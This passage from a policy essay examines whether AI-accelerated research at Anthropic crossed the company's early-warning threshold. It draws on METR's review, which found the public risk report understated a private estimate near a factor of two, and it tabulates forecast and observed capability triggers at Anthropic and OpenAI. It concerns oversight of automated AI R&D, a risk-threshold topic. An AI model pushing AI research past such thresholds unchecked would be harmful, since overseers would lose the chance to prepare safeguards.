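A growth rate of 1.9 looks just short of the threshold, and METR attributes only about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which lowers the figure to $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$. But METR compared current progress with a period that began in March 2024, whereas the policy's base period began in 2018, when progress was probably slower. Suppose the index rose by 8 points a year in the policy's base period and 14 in METR's. Growth would now be $1.9 \times 14 = 26.6$ points a year, and AI would account for 80 per cent of the extra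 12.6, or about 10. AI alone would then add more points each year than the index gained in a year of the policy's base period, and Cotra would be right. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, AI would add only 4.5 points a year, well below the 8 needed to reach the threshold.

Under an observed trigger, a company can spend months arguing about whether 1.9 times the earlier growth rate counts as double. A forecast trigger would not require anyone to settle this. If METR's interval is read as a probability distribution, roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 per cent chance that growth has at least doubled since METR's base period, far above a cutoff of 10 or 20 per cent.

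Anthropic had faced almost the same question in August. In its public risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2, which someone using a probability cutoff would need to know. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

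In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR had asked for more leading indicators and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research by itself.

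Anthropic's first public response neither accepted nor rejected Cotra's claim. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. He also wrote that Anthropic had arranged the study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. The company therefore acted on a forecast, though it did so by commissioning a measurement.

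### How much notice the decisions gave

| Statement or decision | Kind | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects its next model may need ASL-3, February 2025 | Forecast about a later model | About three months before Opus 4 |
| Opus 4 under ASL-3, May 2025 | Doubt about a present model | At release |
| OpenAI expects High models in biology, June 2025 | Forecast about later models | About one month before ChatGPT agent |
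| ChatGPT agent treated as High, July 2025 | Doubt about a present model | At launch |
| OpenAI plans for High in cybersecurity, December 2025 | Forecast about all new models | About two months before GPT-5.3-Codex |
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, February 2026 | Doubt about a present model | At launch |
| Astra possibly Critical, August 2026 | Doubt about a present model | 25 days before OpenAI confirmed it |
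| Anthropic delays its next model, autumn 2026 | General caution about a later model | Before pre-training |

Both companies were willing to act without proof of a crossing when they already had a model and the safeguard let them release it. They have less of a record of accepting delays to research, and both examples in the table date from the second half of 2026. Their forecasts about later models came one to three months before the models. That is enough time to improve a filter but far too little to build strong weight security, although the companies may have started work before making their forecasts public.

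None of the public statements described here gives a numerical probability of a crossing. The closest is the phrase "substantial probability". A systematic search might still find a decision based on a published number. Without such a number, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have prepared for ASL-3 at a probability of 20 per cent or only at 60, or whether it would act at the same probability next time.

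The table also includes only decisions that the companies chose to announce. A developer that saw an alarming forecast and carried on as before would have little reason to publish it, so these cases can't show how often developers act on such forecasts.
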